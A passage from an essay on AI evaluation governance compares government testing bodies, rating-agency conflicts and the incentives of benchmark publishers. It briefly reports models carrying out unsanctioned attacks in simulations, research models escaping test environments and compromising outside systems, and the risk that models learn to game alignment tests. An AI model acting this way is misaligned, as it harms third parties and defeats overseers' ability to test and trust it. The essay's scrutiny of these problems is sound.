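AISI left the names of models and companies out of the trends report, so readers can't use it to check a particular developer's claims. AISI has named models elsewhere, as in September 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

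A developer can't pay AISI for a good result, but it can withhold a model from it, as Anthropic did that month. The next month, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its initials changed from CAISI after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Congress gave CAISSI "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI gets nearly eight times as much.

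Still, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to a NIST release that OrangeSlices AI reposted. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards, which let testers see dangerous abilities more clearly than the public versions would (NIST, 2026).

The public sees little of this work. The centre's recent news items on NIST's site name two models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. This may simply be because anyone can download those models, while testing an unreleased American model requires an agreement with its developer. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the centre's duties. That duty gives the centre a political reason to publish bad news about Chinese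 models and keep quiet about American ones, whether or not it does so.

A critic in Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* calls the centre's tests "not independent of industry influence" and wants public research to cover concerns such as privacy, not just national security. The government's framework for deciding which leading models companies can release is secret. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a lawsuit produced 132 pages of records that disclosed very little.

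The European Union depends less on developers' consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can in certain cases demand access to a general-purpose model and test it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But the office has mostly published rules and guidance, and it does not appear to have produced a regular series of capability measurements. It has no large testing budget like AISI's, though in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

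The EU's code of practice also asks developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often get little of any of these, and that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access.

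### Official numbers without official tests

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does not need developers' consent because it works from published evidence. It says more than 50 experts spent five years on its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with humans on nine abilities, from language to manipulating objects, each on a five-level scale. It released a trial version in June 2025 and later published the methods, along with a draft indicator of consciousness that it had held back. OECD (2026) used the indicators to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI. The OECD does not appear to publish a separate budget for the indicators.

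These scales describe AI as a whole, so no company gains much from a higher level on them. But the indicators add another publisher without any new measurements, so the OECD can't include a score that a developer withheld, and a faulty public benchmark can mislead its experts too.

ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* advised the US government to set up a central benchmarking office that would maintain a portfolio of important benchmarks, publish regular reports, and work with outside benchmark organisations instead of starting from scratch. ARC Prize is one of those organisations, so it could gain money or prestige from the plan. Regular official reports still seem a good idea, but someone without a benchmark of their own should choose the portfolio.

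### How governments bent the World Bank's ranking

For almost two decades, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked economies, about 190 in later years, by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Governments cared a lot about their rank. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China fell from 78th to 85th. The Bank was then asking its member countries for more capital and needed China's support. Staff reviewed China's data and changed several entries, and the Bank published China's rank as 78th.

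The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 the firm reported that pressure had come from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. It also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended the ranking. Georgieva, who by then ran the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her and kept her job.

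The Bank also sold governments advice on improving their business rules, and an outside panel of economists urged it to stop selling advice aimed at raising a country's score. Arena has a similar conflict when it sells developers an analysis of what its voters like.

Open data would not have been enough to catch the changes to China's entries. Researchers at the Center for Global Development had used published data to show that most of the swings in Chile's rank came from changes in method. But China's entries relied on confidential answers from local lawyers and accountants, and only insiders could see that someone had reinterpreted those answers. The changes came to light because staff reported them internally.

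The replacement, Business Ready, has no overall ranking, so governments have no single rank to fight over. AISI's decision not to name models has the same advantage of giving developers and ministers less reason to pressure the institute.

### Repeating, opening and sealing the tests

A funded replication that timed engineers on the 26 long tasks for which METR has no human times would cost more than $47,000, or about half of one percent of the American centre's $10 million. The replication would reveal errors in METR's times only if the new team hired its own engineers. It would reduce concentration only slightly, since METR would still have chosen what to measure.

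Replicators can also fill in scores that a developer left out, but only for models the developer has released. A rival developer shouldn't pay for this work, because it would benefit from a lower score.

Publishing the tasks lets any outsider look for mistakes. FutureHouse reported errors in Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly public, six months after its release. Epoch AI kept most FrontierMath problems private and took 19 months to complete the review that found errors in them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues for public, standardised tests. Taylor set up the American centre and now runs an AI company.

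Once tasks are public, every developer may train its models on them, which would create a new error shared by all publishers using those tasks. Publishers could avoid much of this by releasing tasks only when they replace them. Releasing tasks doesn't change who pays the publisher or add another publisher.

Google DeepMind has tried a different approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to run tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other. With this method, OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without getting the answers. AVERI, an auditing group, took no compensation for its work on the pilot, according to MINT Research. The method doesn't fix a bad question, though, and a developer could still withhold a poor result unless the tester has the right to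 publish it.

### Why access is not evidence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered or verified it. Evaluators inside the companies might have been able to. If there were several, a developer would find it harder to rely on one friendly evaluator, and no single evaluator would control what the public learns.

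Competing sources would share errors if they all worked from the same internal survey or the same benchmark scores. Disclosure under the AEF-1 standard can reveal some of their ties to the developer, but it can't make their methods differ.

Leading companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. Readers can learn little from an evaluator's clean report unless they know how likely the evaluator was to find a problem. If there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and the evaluator would find such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%. If the evaluator would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%.

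In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. This is hard for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests. In the example above, nobody would know whether the detection rate was 90% or 30%.

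### What changed for credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies once charged investors, but since the 1970s most of their income has come from issuers, the companies and governments whose debt they rate. Before the financial crisis, an issuer could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies and hire the one with the most generous preliminary opinion. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

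After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let credit rating agencies keep charging the issuers whose securities they rated, but required more disclosure. The EU made agencies list the complex securities that issuers had shown them for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hired another agency. Arena could publish a similar list of the unreleased models it tests.

American rules now require anyone arranging such a security to share the data with rival credit-rating agencies, so that those agencies can publish ratings nobody ordered. Few agencies have done so, because the analysis is expensive and nobody pays for it. Evaluators with access to an AI developer but no budget would have the same problem.

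Congress also tried to make the agencies legally liable for ratings quoted in offering documents. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. This froze part of the bond market, where issuers were required to quote ratings, and the regulator suspended that requirement within days. A few publishers that everyone depends on are hard to discipline. The United States has about ten officially recognised agencies, yet S&P, Moody's and Fitch account for around 95% of outstanding ratings.

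More competition can make ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that were less useful for predicting default. But Han Xia found that when Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative. The results probably differ because an issuer can threaten to take its business to Fitch but can't hire Egan-Jones in place of S&P to get a higher rating.

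Under the accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings, TechSpot reports. The old ratings market had the same weakness. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the proposed FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for independent verification. If developers could choose and pay the verifiers, lenient verifiers might well get more business.

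*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes auditors that companies, governments and donors would all fund, with no funder large enough to control them. An auditor would get each model at least a week before release and publish the results at launch. If a company wanted its own test settings, the auditor could also report the score under standard ones, which would have exposed the ten-point gap on GPQA Diamond immediately. But the company would request the tests, so it could still leave out any it expected to do badly on.

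### The case against more publishers

New benchmarks reduced concentration in Cebrian and colleagues' simulation, but they also give developers more results to choose from. Suppose k developers have equally good models and n publishers rank them, with luck alone deciding each ranking. The chance that a particular developer comes first at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

Suppose five developers are equally likely to come first in any ranking, and each publisher produces one independent ranking. The chance that a given developer comes first at least once is 20% with one publisher, 49% with three and 89% with ten. With ten publishers, nearly every developer could truthfully advertise a first place.

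If the publishers' errors were unrelated, a reader would get a more accurate figure by averaging all ten results, but few newspaper readers will do that. Ten publishers would also compete for the same donors and skilled staff, so each might produce a smaller and less careful test.

This is a good reason not to add ten more leaderboards, which are already plentiful, but a weak reason not to have a second team measure the time horizon. With two publishers, a developer's chance of a lucky first place would rise from 20% to 36%, but readers would learn how much the horizons change when a different team writes the tasks and times the engineers. Developers would also have less room to pick a flattering result if an official body named the tests before each launch and published every score.
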